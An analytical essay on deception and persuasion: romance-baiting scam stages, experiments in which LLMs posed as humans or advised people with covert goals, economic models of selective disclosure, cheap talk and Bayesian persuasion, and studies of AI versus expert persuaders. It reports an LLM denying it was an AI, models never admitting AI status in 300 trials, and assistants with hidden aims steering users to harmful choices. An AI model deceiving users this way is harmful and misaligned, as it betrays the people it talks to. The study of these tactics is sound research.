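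The Hook is a text message that seems to have gone to the wrong number, or an approach from a profile on a dating site or social network. Within a few conversations, the worker has to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investing experience. The team then decides whether to continue, favouring people with money who seem lonely, eager to connect and not very sceptical, and dropping those who rarely reply or keep expressing doubts.

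Because of this screening, the average person's vigilance is a poor guide to how well the scam works. A scam that would fail with almost everyone can still be profitable if those people leave early, at little cost to the scammers.

In the Line stage, workers message the target every day, mirror the target's interests and values, and describe an invented past. They have scripts to copy, and one survivor also described training in how to provide "emotional value". Their characters are usually attractive, rich and self-made. Another survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry and longed for love. These details would attract a target but gave him little to check. Most men wouldn't ask many questions about the beauty industry, and a woman with her own income didn't seem to be after their money.

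The worker gradually brings up investing, posing as a successful friend who offers to share what they know. If the target asks for a video call, software can replace the worker's face with the character's for a few minutes.

Once the target trusts the character, senior staff take over for the Sinker. They lead the victim to a fake investment site, where a small first investment appears to grow. Often the scammers let the victim withdraw some real money, which can mislead even a cautious person who makes a withdrawal to test the site. They then press for larger and more urgent investments. When the victim tries to withdraw those, the site demands fees, freezes the account or reports an error. Victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

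In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, which consist almost entirely of text. An LLM could do much of this work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. None described an LLM running the whole Line stage alone. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because the labour of trafficked people was still cheaper.

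### The seven-day study

Gressel and colleagues next tested whether an LLM could build this kind of trust without human help. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to message two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was an LLM, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

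Both partners had similar characters and a plan for each day based on scam playbooks, though the conversations remained platonic. Software made the LLM seem more human by splitting its replies into short messages, adding small typing errors, and waiting a few minutes before sending them. It could also start a new conversation if a volunteer was silent for a long time.

On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The LLM succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%. Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people.

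Gressel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for the difference in the volunteers' overall trust in the two partners. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none. It doesn't apply to whether the volunteers installed the app. If exactly ten people said yes to the LLM and four to the human, a standard test for paired answers gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many said yes to both. The difference in compliance could therefore be real or due to chance.

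The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the LLM recommended a productivity app, so some volunteers may just have found one app more useful. The human partners lacked a scammer's months of practice and desperation. The 46% is close to useless as a measure of how many people an LLM could defraud, because most of the volunteers came from a university community and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

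The results on trust are more informative. Volunteers rated the LLM clearly higher for emotional trust and how connected they felt to it. Its lead in reliability was smaller, and chance could more easily explain it (p = 0.076). They also sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One volunteer called it a very good listener who was interested in everything, and another described its company as "almost addictive". The LLM's ability to respond warmly to every message may have mattered more than any skill at deception, since employees who chat with strangers as part of their job have limited time and attention.

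The LLM sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but apologizing for being forgetful was enough to repair the damage. One volunteer grew suspicious because the replies were so caring, and asked whether the supposed man was using AI to write them. The LLM answered that he was typing between work projects. The volunteer believed this and came to picture a software developer who was bored at home and missed his parents. Weizenbaum had described how people make the explanation for an oddity part of the character in this way.

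When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people who learn the answer come to see earlier oddities as obvious signs. Hindsight bias may explain why the signs seemed clear afterward, but not how the volunteers chose the right partner, since guessing would have been right only half the time. They apparently had the evidence all week and made little use of it until somebody raised the question, which is roughly what Levine's truth-default theory would predict.

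Asking the partner directly would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial LLMs the same instructions and asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" In 300 attempts, none of the models disclosed that it was an AI.

Software that screens messages for harmful content also failed to detect romance-baiting scams. In tests on 250 invented conversations of each type, one filter, LlamaGuard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax scams, which rely on urgent and threatening language. It flagged only 2% of romance-baiting conversations, all for the wrong reasons. Until the Sinker, a romance-baiting scam consists mostly of friendly messages, so a person who watches for threats or requests for money would also have little to notice.

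### Hidden aims and emotional tactics

A romance-baiting scam combines a false identity, a long relationship and heavy emotional pressure, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the deception. Experiments with AI advisers can separate the emotional tactics from the false identity and the long relationship. Participants know they are talking to an AI but not what it is trying to achieve.

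In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people faced imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options involved giving up on the problem, venting or self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help them, another had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim and a set of established psychological tactics for achieving it.

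The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

| Decision | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The financial figures come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the assistant with only a hidden aim.

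The hidden aim made a large difference, and adding emotional tactics made no further difference. An LLM with a hidden aim may use some of these tactics without instructions, so the result doesn't mean they are useless. It suggests that whoever sets up such an assistant needs no expertise in psychology.

There is little sign in Sabour and colleagues' study that people resisted manipulation better when the decision was emotional. Compared with the helpful assistant, the one with a hidden aim raised the rate of harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in emotional decisions and 33 in financial ones, or about 27 in financial ones using the abstract's figures. Sabour and colleagues concluded that people are less easily swayed in emotional decisions because only 32.2% of those ended in a harmful switch, compared with 49.4% of financial ones. But these percentages include people who talked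 to the helpful assistant, who also made fewer harmful switches in the emotional scenarios.

The assistant with tactics mostly made itself pleasant. It tried to please people in 46% of its replies in emotional scenarios and 30% in financial ones, but tried to make them feel guilty in only 5% and 2%. It also reassured people and reinforced what they already thought. In the financial scenarios, 29% of the people who talked to it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. The tactics may have made the assistant more conspicuous without making it more effective. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% of people mentioned such signs with either version.

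Akbulut and colleagues studied a similar question in a much larger study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others read a set of cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, all of them could act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or donating part of their payment.

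The researchers always gave the model a covert goal. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. For others, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. They counted the cues only in the policy conversations, where at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

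The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or acted. If such cues were what changed people's minds, the first group should have been much easier to persuade. In the policy studies, both versions of the model persuaded more people than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Outside the policy studies, the instruction to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing view of an investment and more people to reverse their view of a supplement.

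The results for individual cues were also mixed. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, so the direction of cause is unclear. A model might use fear or guilt mainly on people who are already resisting, and these appeals would then be associated with failure even if they helped a little. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct the results for the number of comparisons they made.

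The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. This could be partly because the health cards it competed with contained reviews from supposed focus groups, and people found them unusually persuasive. Participants also thought the model was more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so the findings may not apply to people in general.

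Emotional tactics therefore don't seem to explain most of what an AI adviser with a covert goal can achieve in a short conversation. Earlier research that Akbulut and colleagues cite suggests that the amount of factual material the model provides explains more.

### When emotion matters most

These experiments were a poor test of emotions that depend on a relationship. A participant who disagrees with Gemini after five exchanges loses nothing, and an appeal to guilt from an assistant they have just met may seem strange. In a romance-baiting scam, a victim who doubts the investment also has to doubt a friend, and might lose the only person who asks about their day. Akbulut and colleagues note that they didn't study companionship or romance. Gressel and colleagues studied something like companionship, and the LLM's clearest advantage was in emotional trust. Their small study is weak evidence,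 but it is closer to the situation where we would expect emotional pressure to work.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, would combine such a relationship with a company's interest in keeping the user talking. Researchers have started to test LLMs for the relevant behaviour. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for manipulative design, covers tactics for retaining users and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Akbulut and colleagues argue that such tests can't establish manipulation, because they measure only what a model writes, not how a person responds.

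Flattery becomes deceptive when it is meant to leave someone with a false belief, for example that a bad plan is a good one. It then meets less resistance than most other deception because it agrees with what the target already thinks. The reassurance that Sabour and colleagues saw from their assistant may have met little resistance for the same reason. A user may also have no reason to question the motives of someone who seems to be simply supportive.

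Emotion may also matter more when people feel they have no time to check. *Inside Deception*, a short paper by Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), looks for ways to calculate such effects. For time pressure, it adopts a formula that best fitted the judgements of 197 people in an earlier study:

time pressure = J × (time needed − time available) / time needed

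J converts the result to whatever scale people use for their answers, such as 0 to 10. Suppose the saver thinks she needs ten days to compare funds, and the adviser tells her the offer closes in two days. The fraction is (10 − 2) / 10, or 0.8, so the pressure would be 8 on that scale. If she had five days, the pressure would be 5.

The pressure she feels depends on how much time she believes she has and how much she believes she needs, so the adviser can create it by inventing a deadline or giving her a lot to read. Masters and colleagues use the same formula for scarcity, with amounts in place of times, and suggest that trust, ego, guilt and greed could each trigger poor decisions or make them worse. The formula describes how pressed people feel, but their proposals came from a workshop rather than an experiment on fraud, so it can't be used to predict how likely people are to give in.

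The experiments with AI advisers don't settle how much urgency adds to a deceiver's influence. Sabour and colleagues' assistant used urgency in only 3% of its replies in the financial scenarios and in almost none in the emotional ones. Participants also didn't have to make a same-day decision about their own money.

Some people may also be more vulnerable than others. In the same study, participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful financial option, but the researchers examined several traits, so this could be a chance finding. They rightly excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing, but this probably removed some of the people scammers would most want to target.

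Scam compounds leave weeks of friendly conversation to inexperienced staff who follow scripts, but hand the victim to their most skilled staff when they ask for money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage was too important to automate, because it requires someone to read the victim's emotions closely and respond at once to any resistance.

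## How an informed speaker can steer a listener who knows less

An adviser who knows more about a fund than a saver does can mislead her by choosing which facts to show her, even if she checks every one of them. Economists have studied this with simplified models of a sender and a receiver. Frechette (2017) sorts the main models by whether the receiver can verify the message and whether the sender commits in advance to a way of reporting. Both strongly affect what the receiver needs to know to avoid being misled.

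### Showing only the favourable evidence

Suppose the adviser tells the saver that the managed fund will beat the market over the next ten years. The adviser has read 20 independent analysts' reports on the question, each with a 60% chance of being right. The claim is false, but 8 of the reports support it, which is the expected number when each has a 40% chance of being wrong.

He shows her those 8 reports and doesn't mention the other 12. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). If she starts with even odds and takes the 8 reports for all there are, her odds become:

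1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 to 1, or 96% confidence

If she knew that he had held back 12 unfavourable reports, each of those would divide her odds by 1.5:

1.5⁸ / 1.5¹² ≈ 0.2 to 1, or about 16% confidence

Every report she saw was genuine, but the adviser had picked them, and she mistakenly treated them as if they had reached her by chance.

A better-informed adviser has more evidence to choose from. If he had read 100 reports on the same false claim, he could expect about 40 to support it. By showing the listener only 20 of those, he could raise her odds that the claim is true to more than 3,000 to 1.

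To be safe, the saver has to know how many reports he read, not just that he hides the unfavourable ones. Suppose she knows he hides them, but thinks he is as likely to have read 10 reports as 20. If he shows her 8 favourable reports, they are strong evidence for the claim if he read 10, but evidence against it if he read 20. Weighing both possibilities, she should be about 45% confident in the claim, so she has learned almost nothing from the reports.

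A careful sender can also make the selection harder to notice. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the receiver can't verify how much data there was or whether the sender left anything out. The sender's best strategy is then roughly to make an inflated claim and show a lot of data in the proportions people would expect if the claim were true. Eight favourable reports out of eight might look odd to the saver, since even a true claim would produce that less than 2% of the time. The adviser could add five of the unfavourable reports, which brings the favourable share close to the 60% she would expect. If she took the 13 for the full set, she would be 77% confident. That is less than the 96% she would reach from the eight alone, but she might also take the bad news as a sign of his candour.

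A second speaker with the opposite interest can protect even a listener who doesn't consider that speakers choose what to show. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a model in which a jury treats the evidence litigants choose to produce as a random sample. When both sides produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. Similarly, a rival adviser who showed the saver the other 12 reports would bring her down to 16%, even if she didn't think about anyone's motives.

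### When silence should give the speaker away

Without a rival, the saver can ask the adviser for whatever is missing and treat a refusal as bad news. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed how well this works when a speaker can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose an independent auditor grades funds from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each grade is equally common. An adviser can show the saver his fund's certificate or say nothing, and she will invest more the better she thinks the fund is. If every adviser said nothing, she would assume an average grade of 3, so advisers with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates. The silent advisers would then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an adviser with a 3 would do better to show his. That would lower the average among silent advisers to 1.5, so an adviser with a 2 would show his too. Only advisers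 with a 1 would stay silent, and the saver could treat silence as proof of the worst grade. Economists call this process unravelling.

If unravelling worked perfectly, the saver could be safe even if she knew nothing about funds. She would only need to know that the adviser has a certificate, can show it freely, and wants her to think well of the fund.

But advisers don't always have a certificate. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) considers sellers who have to pay for testing and reporting, so their silence may just mean that a test wasn't worth the price. If four funds in ten had no grade and were otherwise typical, advisers whose funds were graded 1 or 2 could stay silent and pass them off as untested. A saver whose adviser was silent could then expect an average grade of about 2.4, but couldn't tell an untested fund from a bad one.

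People also don't infer as firmly as they should that withheld information is probably unfavourable. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

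If the saver in the grades example assumed that silence meant 2.5, advisers whose funds had a grade of 1 or 2 would have no reason to reveal it, and she would overrate those funds by a full grade on average. A professional buyer who deals with hundreds of sellers might learn to correct this mistake, but someone who chooses a retirement fund once or twice in a lifetime gets little feedback, and it arrives years later. According to an article about this research on VoxEU, a website for economists, policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

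### Talk that the listener cannot verify

Often there is no certificate, and the adviser just gives his opinion. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be verified. A rational saver can still learn from cheap talk by an adviser who has a stake in her decision, if their interests are close enough. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that vague statements can then be credible even though exact ones are not. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem was right.

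Suppose the best amount for the saver to put into the managed fund is equally likely to be anything from nothing to her whole £50,000. The adviser knows the best amount and would like her to invest £2,500 more than that, so his bias is one-twentieth of her savings. She knows about his bias, but not the best amount. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount she invests and the amount that person would prefer.

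If the listener believed any figure the speaker named, he would overstate it by £2,500. She would foresee this and subtract £2,500, so he would add £5,000, and so on. He therefore cannot credibly give an exact figure, only one of three vague statements.

| He recommends | When the best amount is | She invests |
|---|---|---|
| A little | £0 to £6,667 | £3,333 |
| Some | £6,667 to £23,333 | £15,000 |
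| A lot | £23,333 to £50,000 | £36,667 |

She invests the middle of each range because that is her best estimate. He has no reason to lie, because he can only exaggerate in large steps. If the best amount is £6,000, he would like her to invest £8,500. If he recommends "a little", she invests £5,167 less than he would like. If he recommends "some", she invests £6,500 more than he would like, so he prefers to recommend "a little", which is the truth.

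As fractions of her savings, the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. At each cut-off, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring statements, so the amount he wants has to lie halfway between the two investments they lead to. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives a simple rule from this:

next cut-off = 2 × current cut-off − previous cut-off + 4 × bias

So each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 1/5 of her savings. If the lowest range has width w, three ranges fill the scale when w + (w + 1/5) + (w + 2/5) = 1, which gives w = 2/15. With four ranges, w would be negative, so this bias allows at most three.

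With a bias of 1/4, or £12,500, the second range would have to be wider than the first by the saver's entire savings, which leaves no room for the first. Wherever she drew the line between "a little" and "a lot", the adviser would prefer to say "a lot" if the right amount were just below it, so she would have to keep lowering the line until it reached zero. At this bias or any larger one, a rational saver learns nothing from the adviser.

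With the smaller bias, the three statements reduce her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about £14,400 to £6,300. Her estimates are also right on average, so the adviser does not get his extra £2,500. His bias only reduces the information she receives, which hurts them both, so he would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

Even this much communication isn't guaranteed. If the saver ignores everything the speaker says, he has no reason to make it informative, and if it isn't informative, she is right to ignore it. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists, though in this example both would prefer the one with three statements.

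Cheap talk is safe only if the receiver knows how biased the sender is. A saver who thought the adviser had no bias would believe his exact figures and invest £2,500 too much every time. If she is unsure whether he is biased, she may also doubt an honest adviser. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which a sender who shares the receiver's interests can be fully believed only when the news is low enough. The saver can trust a small figure more than a large one because a biased adviser would have little reason to recommend a small investment.

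Uncertainty about motives also makes a good record less reassuring. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes Joel Sobel's model of repeated conversations, in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy does too until a lie would gain enough to be worth the loss of reputation. The scammers who let their victims withdraw small sums follow the same pattern. Accurate advice about small matters is therefore weak evidence that a sender will be honest about a large one.

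A speaker and listener whose interests conflict on one question can still communicate about another. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who only cares whether the buyer buys something. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but can credibly say which is better. If each product's value to the buyer and the value of buying nothing are drawn evenly from 0 to 1, saying which product is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, an adviser who earns the same commission on every fund might give a saver poor advice on whether to buy a fund, but good advice on which one to buy. Wolitzky questions how robust this is, because even a slightly higher commission on one fund could determine which one the adviser praises.

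### Choosing what to investigate

So far, the sender has decided what to report after learning the facts. A sender may also be able to decide which facts anyone learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a rational judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the result in full.

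With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
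| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. (At 50% she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so a cautious prosecutor would make the investigation slightly more accurate.) She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

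Bayes' rule requires her beliefs to average out to the 30% she started with, and they do, since she thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60% of cases and 0% likely in the other 40%. A perfect investigation would make her certain of guilt in 30 of every 100 cases, but the prosecutor only needs her to think guilt is 50% likely. He therefore chooses an investigation that gives the same result for the 30 guilty people and 30 of the innocent ones.

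The judge decides 70 out of 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. The investigation gives her real information, but the prosecutor designed it so that only he benefits.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to lobbyists who fund studies and sellers who offer free trials. The company behind the managed fund could similarly use a questionnaire to tell savers whether the fund suits them. If it would suit 20 savers in 100, the company could design the questionnaire so that those 20 and 20 of the others get a yes. If savers buy whenever the fund has at least an even chance of suiting them, all 40 would buy, even if the company published exactly how the questionnaire worked.

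Kamenica (2019) notes that research on Bayesian persuasion focuses on receivers who understand how the information came about. This knowledge keeps the judge's beliefs accurate, and on average she does no worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor, but he can still influence her. To limit his influence, she would need a say in what to investigate or a stricter standard of proof. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, he could get at most 3.3 innocent people convicted along with the 30 guilty, or about 33% of all defendants.

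Real judges probably consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided he doesn't underestimate her aversion. If he designed an investigation for a judge who needed a 50% probability of guilt to convict, and she actually needed 60%, she would acquit everyone.

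The assumption that the prosecutor can't hide or alter a result is harder to defend. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) points out that expecting a sender to commit credibly to a way of reporting is unreasonable in many settings. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases between full commitment and none, where an official body usually follows its announced procedure but sometimes releases whatever message its leader wants, and the receiver can't tell which happened.

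Suppose the prosecutor in the example can secretly replace 30% of the test results with ones that point to guilt. A judge who doesn't know this convicts 72 out of 100 defendants and believes that half of those she convicts are guilty, when only 42% are. If she knows how often he replaces results, she won't convict on a result that points to guilt unless he makes the genuine tests more accurate. Once he can replace more than 3/7 of the results, no genuine test is accurate enough to persuade her, and she acquits everyone.

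### Steered or deceived

When the prosecutor reported honestly, he steered the judge without deceiving her, because she correctly believed that each defendant she convicted had a 50% chance of being guilty. He deceived her when he secretly replaced results, because she still believed the chance was 50% when it was 42%.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, draw much the same distinction. They use "deception" to mean creating false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They treat exploiting a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect, as in a poker bluff, as a separate category.

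A sender can deceive someone using only true statements, as with a palter. The adviser showed the saver 8 genuine reports, and this deceived her because she ended up 96% confident in something that the full evidence made unlikely. The same reports would not have deceived her if she had known how he selected them. In the cheap talk example, an adviser who says "some" leaves her belief vague but not false.

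Steering can still do serious harm. The prosecutor's most successful honest strategy sends thirty innocent people to prison. The receiver is already reasoning correctly, so preventing that harm means changing who controls the evidence or how much evidence a decision requires.

### Listeners who believe too much

In a standard cheap talk model, nobody is systematically deceived, because the receiver knows the sender's bias and allows for it. This is hard to reconcile with everyday experience. Crawford mentions Henry Blodget, a stock analyst at Merrill Lynch who rated companies from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). Between 1999 and 2001, he gave no internet stock a 4 or 5. He kept a favourable public rating on one company while disparaging it in emails to colleagues. If every investor had discounted his ratings correctly, inflating them would have been pointless.

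Kartik and colleagues changed the model by assuming that some receivers take statements literally. Suppose an analyst knows that a share is worth £20, and wants the market's average estimate to be £1 too high. If a fraction α of investors are credulous and the rest understand what the analyst is doing, the published figure will be:

published value = true value + (bias / α)

When 20% of investors are credulous, the analyst publishes an estimate of £25. Credulous investors believe it, everyone else subtracts £5 to get £20, and the average estimate is £21, as the analyst wanted. When only 5% are credulous, the analyst has to publish £40 to raise the average by the same £1. As credulous investors become rarer, the analyst misleads each of them by a larger amount.

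The other investors learn the true value exactly, which they couldn't do in the standard cheap talk model. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, likewise found that the possibility of a naive receiver inflates the language and biases the action, but makes the information more precise. To work out the true value, though, an investor has to know both the analyst's bias and how many other people are credulous. One who thought 40% were credulous, when the true figure was 20%, would subtract only £2.50 and value the share at £22.50.

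The formula also holds only if there is no upper limit to what the analyst can say. On a scale with a maximum, such as Blodget's, exaggeration pushes many good shares to the top rating, and investors can't tell the best ones apart. A £40 valuation of a £20 share might also make even credulous investors suspicious. The direction of the result seems more believable than its size, since a sender who profits only from a gullible minority has reason to aim extreme claims at them.

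Kartik and colleagues conclude that if every investor were sophisticated, a bank would gain by separating its research from its investment banking, because its bias would only make its research less credible. But if some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from deceiving them and may not separate the two unless the law requires it. Penalties for lying can also limit exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders who can lie but face a penalty for it, a case between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In an example from Kartik and colleagues where the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, doubling the penalty rate halves the most that a sender will exaggerate.

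A listener can also be too credulous because they misunderstand the world rather than the speaker. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) models a receiver who can overestimate how often two features of the world occur together. A recommendation can then raise this receiver's belief more than it would raise a rational receiver's. For example, a saver who overestimates how well past growth predicts future growth will be too impressed by an accurate report that a fund grew by 40%. Knowing the adviser's motives would not correct this mistake.

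### How people play these games

Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer tested cheap talk in an experiment based on the Blodget case, which Crawford describes in detail. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message from 1 to 5. The receiver then chose a number, and earned most by matching the true one. The sender earned most if the receiver chose the true number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2.

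With no bias, senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as theory predicts. With a bias of 2, the theory predicts that messages carry no information, and that receivers ignore them and choose 3. In fact, senders exaggerated but still tended to send higher messages when the true number was higher. Receivers followed the messages more than they should have, and chose numbers that were too high on average, even given how senders actually behaved. The pattern was similar with a bias of 1. As the theory predicts, a larger bias reduced the amount of information that got through.

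These receivers were deceived even though they knew about the sender's bias, which was part of the rules of the game. They allowed for it, but not by enough. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites other experiments in which receivers made the opposite error, giving messages too little weight because of general distrust or risk aversion. Whether LLMs share these human biases is still an open question, according to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

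Crawford explains the results with level-k thinking, a theory in which people start from the literal meaning of a message and reason step by step from there. With a bias of 1, a sender who expects to be believed adds 1 to the true number. A receiver who expects this subtracts 1. A sender who expects the subtraction adds 2, and so on. Most people stop after one to three steps, so some trust in the literal meaning remains. A sender who thinks one step further than the receiver can exploit that trust.

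The right amount of doubt therefore depends on how far ahead the sender is thinking, and too much doubt can do as much harm as too little. In an example Crawford takes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao has to choose between an easy main road and the terrible Huarong Road. His enemy Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there, truthfully signalling his position. Cao Cao has read that an army should make a show of force where it is weak. This knowledge of deception leads him to take the fires for a bluff, so he chooses the Huarong Road and is caught.

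People can also make mistakes when nobody sends a message, if they don't ask why someone is willing to deal with them. Crawford describes a betting experiment by Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo, Camerer and Wang. The experiment had three equally likely states, and a bet took place only if both players agreed. Otherwise each earned 10.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 earns from a bet | 25 | 5 | 20 |
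| Player 2 earns from a bet | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 1 learned only whether the state was C, and player 2 learned only whether it was A. If player 1 learns that the state is A or B, betting looks attractive because the average payoff is 15. But player 2 recognizes state A and refuses to bet there, since the bet would earn player 2 nothing. A bet would therefore go ahead only in state B, where player 1 earns only 5, so player 1 should decline unless the state is C. Player 2 can work this out and should then decline in states B and C as well, because a bet could happen only in C, where player 2 earns 5.

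No bets should take place, yet about half the participants chose to bet. They knew the rules and all the possible payoffs, but many didn't consider what they could learn from the other player's agreement. The saver makes the same mistake if she works out how well the average managed fund would suit her but doesn't ask why the adviser is offering her this one.

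## What greater skill at persuasion adds

People respond to arguments, and some persuaders argue much better than others. Cheap talk models leave this out, so in them an eloquent adviser and a clumsy one on the same commission have the same effect on the saver. The best evidence on how much skill adds comes from experiments that compare AI systems with human persuaders. Most of these experiments measure persuasion in general, honest or not, so how far their results apply to deception depends on whether falsehoods are as easy to argue for as truths.

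### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading LLMs, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an LLM about something non-political.

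The AI models moved people about 13 points relative to the control group. Every group of human persuaders did worse.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift relative to control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
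| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and had about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants. The debaters included four world champions, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

No individual persuader clearly beat the AI either. Among the 275 people in the first two experiments, the highest estimated effect was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. Of the people who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

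In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

The rules of the experiments put the human persuaders at a slight disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text, and they couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the participants and could communicate only by text. A friend or a doorstep canvasser might do better against an AI than these results suggest.

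Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people could learn from the AI that had beaten them. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, the debaters' messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

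Restricting the AI worked better. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, margin of error about 1.7). They restricted length and speed together, so the test can't fully separate their effects. But conversations with the restricted AI had about as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so the restricted AI said less mainly because its messages were shorter.

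### The number of claims

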